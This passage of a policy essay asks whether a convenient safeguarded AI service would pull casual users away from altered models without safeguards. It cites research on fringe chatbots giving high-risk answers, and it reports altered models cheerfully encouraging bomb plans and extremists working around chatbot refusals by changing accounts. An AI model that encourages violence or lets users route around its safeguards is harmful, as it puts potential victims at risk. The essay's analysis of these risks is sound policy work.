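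Companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba pay for the expensive part, which is training the original model, and they would presumably keep publishing models even if nobody altered them. File sharing depended much more on its ordinary users, because downloads become slower or impossible when many of them leave, whereas a model on someone's computer works just as well when nobody else has a copy.

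### Would fewer casual users come across harmful material?

This is the best supported of the three. The think tank ISD tested chatbots for *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026). One fringe chatbot gave high-risk answers 162 times out of 180 (90%), while mainstream systems did so about once in 30 answers. More than half of the mainstream models clearly challenged or redirected the user's harmful ideas. The fringe chatbot is a hosted service and may behave differently from a typical altered model, but a casual user who moved from a similar chatbot to a mainstream one would probably see dangerous material much less often.

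In the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US-funded counterterrorism centre, says the way altered models encourage users is more worrying than the information they provide. Some respond to a bomb plan with cheerful enthusiasm, which could be dangerous for a person with no other social contact. Such encouragement could plausibly make casual use harmful, but Hunter was describing the models' responses rather than users he had followed over time.

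It is much less certain that exposure turns casual users into dangerous ones. The IWF cites a 2021 Finnish survey in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing child abuse images had made them think about seeking contact with children. On a further question, 37% said they had sought such contact after viewing the images. The IWF takes this as evidence of a progression, but the survey covered people who were already using abuse images on the dark web, and those who wanted contact with children may have sought out the images for that reason. It also didn't examine people who start with ordinary role-play. There is good reason to keep people away from this material, but we can't use these figures to estimate how many dangerous users began as ordinary ones, which is the number that matters in the fourth row of the table.

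### Would the remaining users be easier to find?

With fewer ordinary users, investigators should also have fewer innocent people to rule out. In the example, 10 of the original 100 users are dangerous. After 36 ordinary users leave, 10 of the remaining 64 are dangerous, or about one in six. That would save investigators some time, but about five in six of the remaining users would still be innocent. If 90% of ordinary users left, just over half of the remaining users would be dangerous.

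A smaller user base can make offenders easier to find only where investigators can see the users, which may be possible on a forum or a commercial website but not on private computers running offline. No study seems to have tested whether this happens. The police operation against 273 suspects targeted a group distributing images, and people who distribute images are visible however many others use the same model harmlessly.

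The IWF says police lose time working out whether an image shows a real child who needs rescuing or was made by AI. Fewer AI images would therefore help real victims, but a safeguarded service would not draw away the people who make them.

### Could wider AI use create new dangerous users?

Better access also attracts people who have never used AI, and some of them may then want what the safeguarded service refuses. Launches of legal alternatives to piracy sometimes increased interest in piracy in this way.

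Suppose that in the example, better access introduces another 1,000 people to AI, and 1% of them later switch to a model without safeguards. If one of these ten people is dangerous and nine are ordinary, the same mix as before, they add 10% to the original harm. Better access prevented only 4%, so harm rises overall. Four people switching would be enough to cancel the gain if they had the same mix, or 36 if they were all ordinary users.

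No study has followed new users from a refusal to a model without safeguards, so the number who make that move could be close to zero. There is stronger evidence that convenient AI creates new misuse on mainstream services themselves. According to interviews in Small Wars Journal, Boko Haram's members grew more enthusiastic as they saw what AI could do, and when a chatbot refused a request, trained members looked for a workaround or changed accounts. As far as the interviews show, they didn't need to leave mainstream services.
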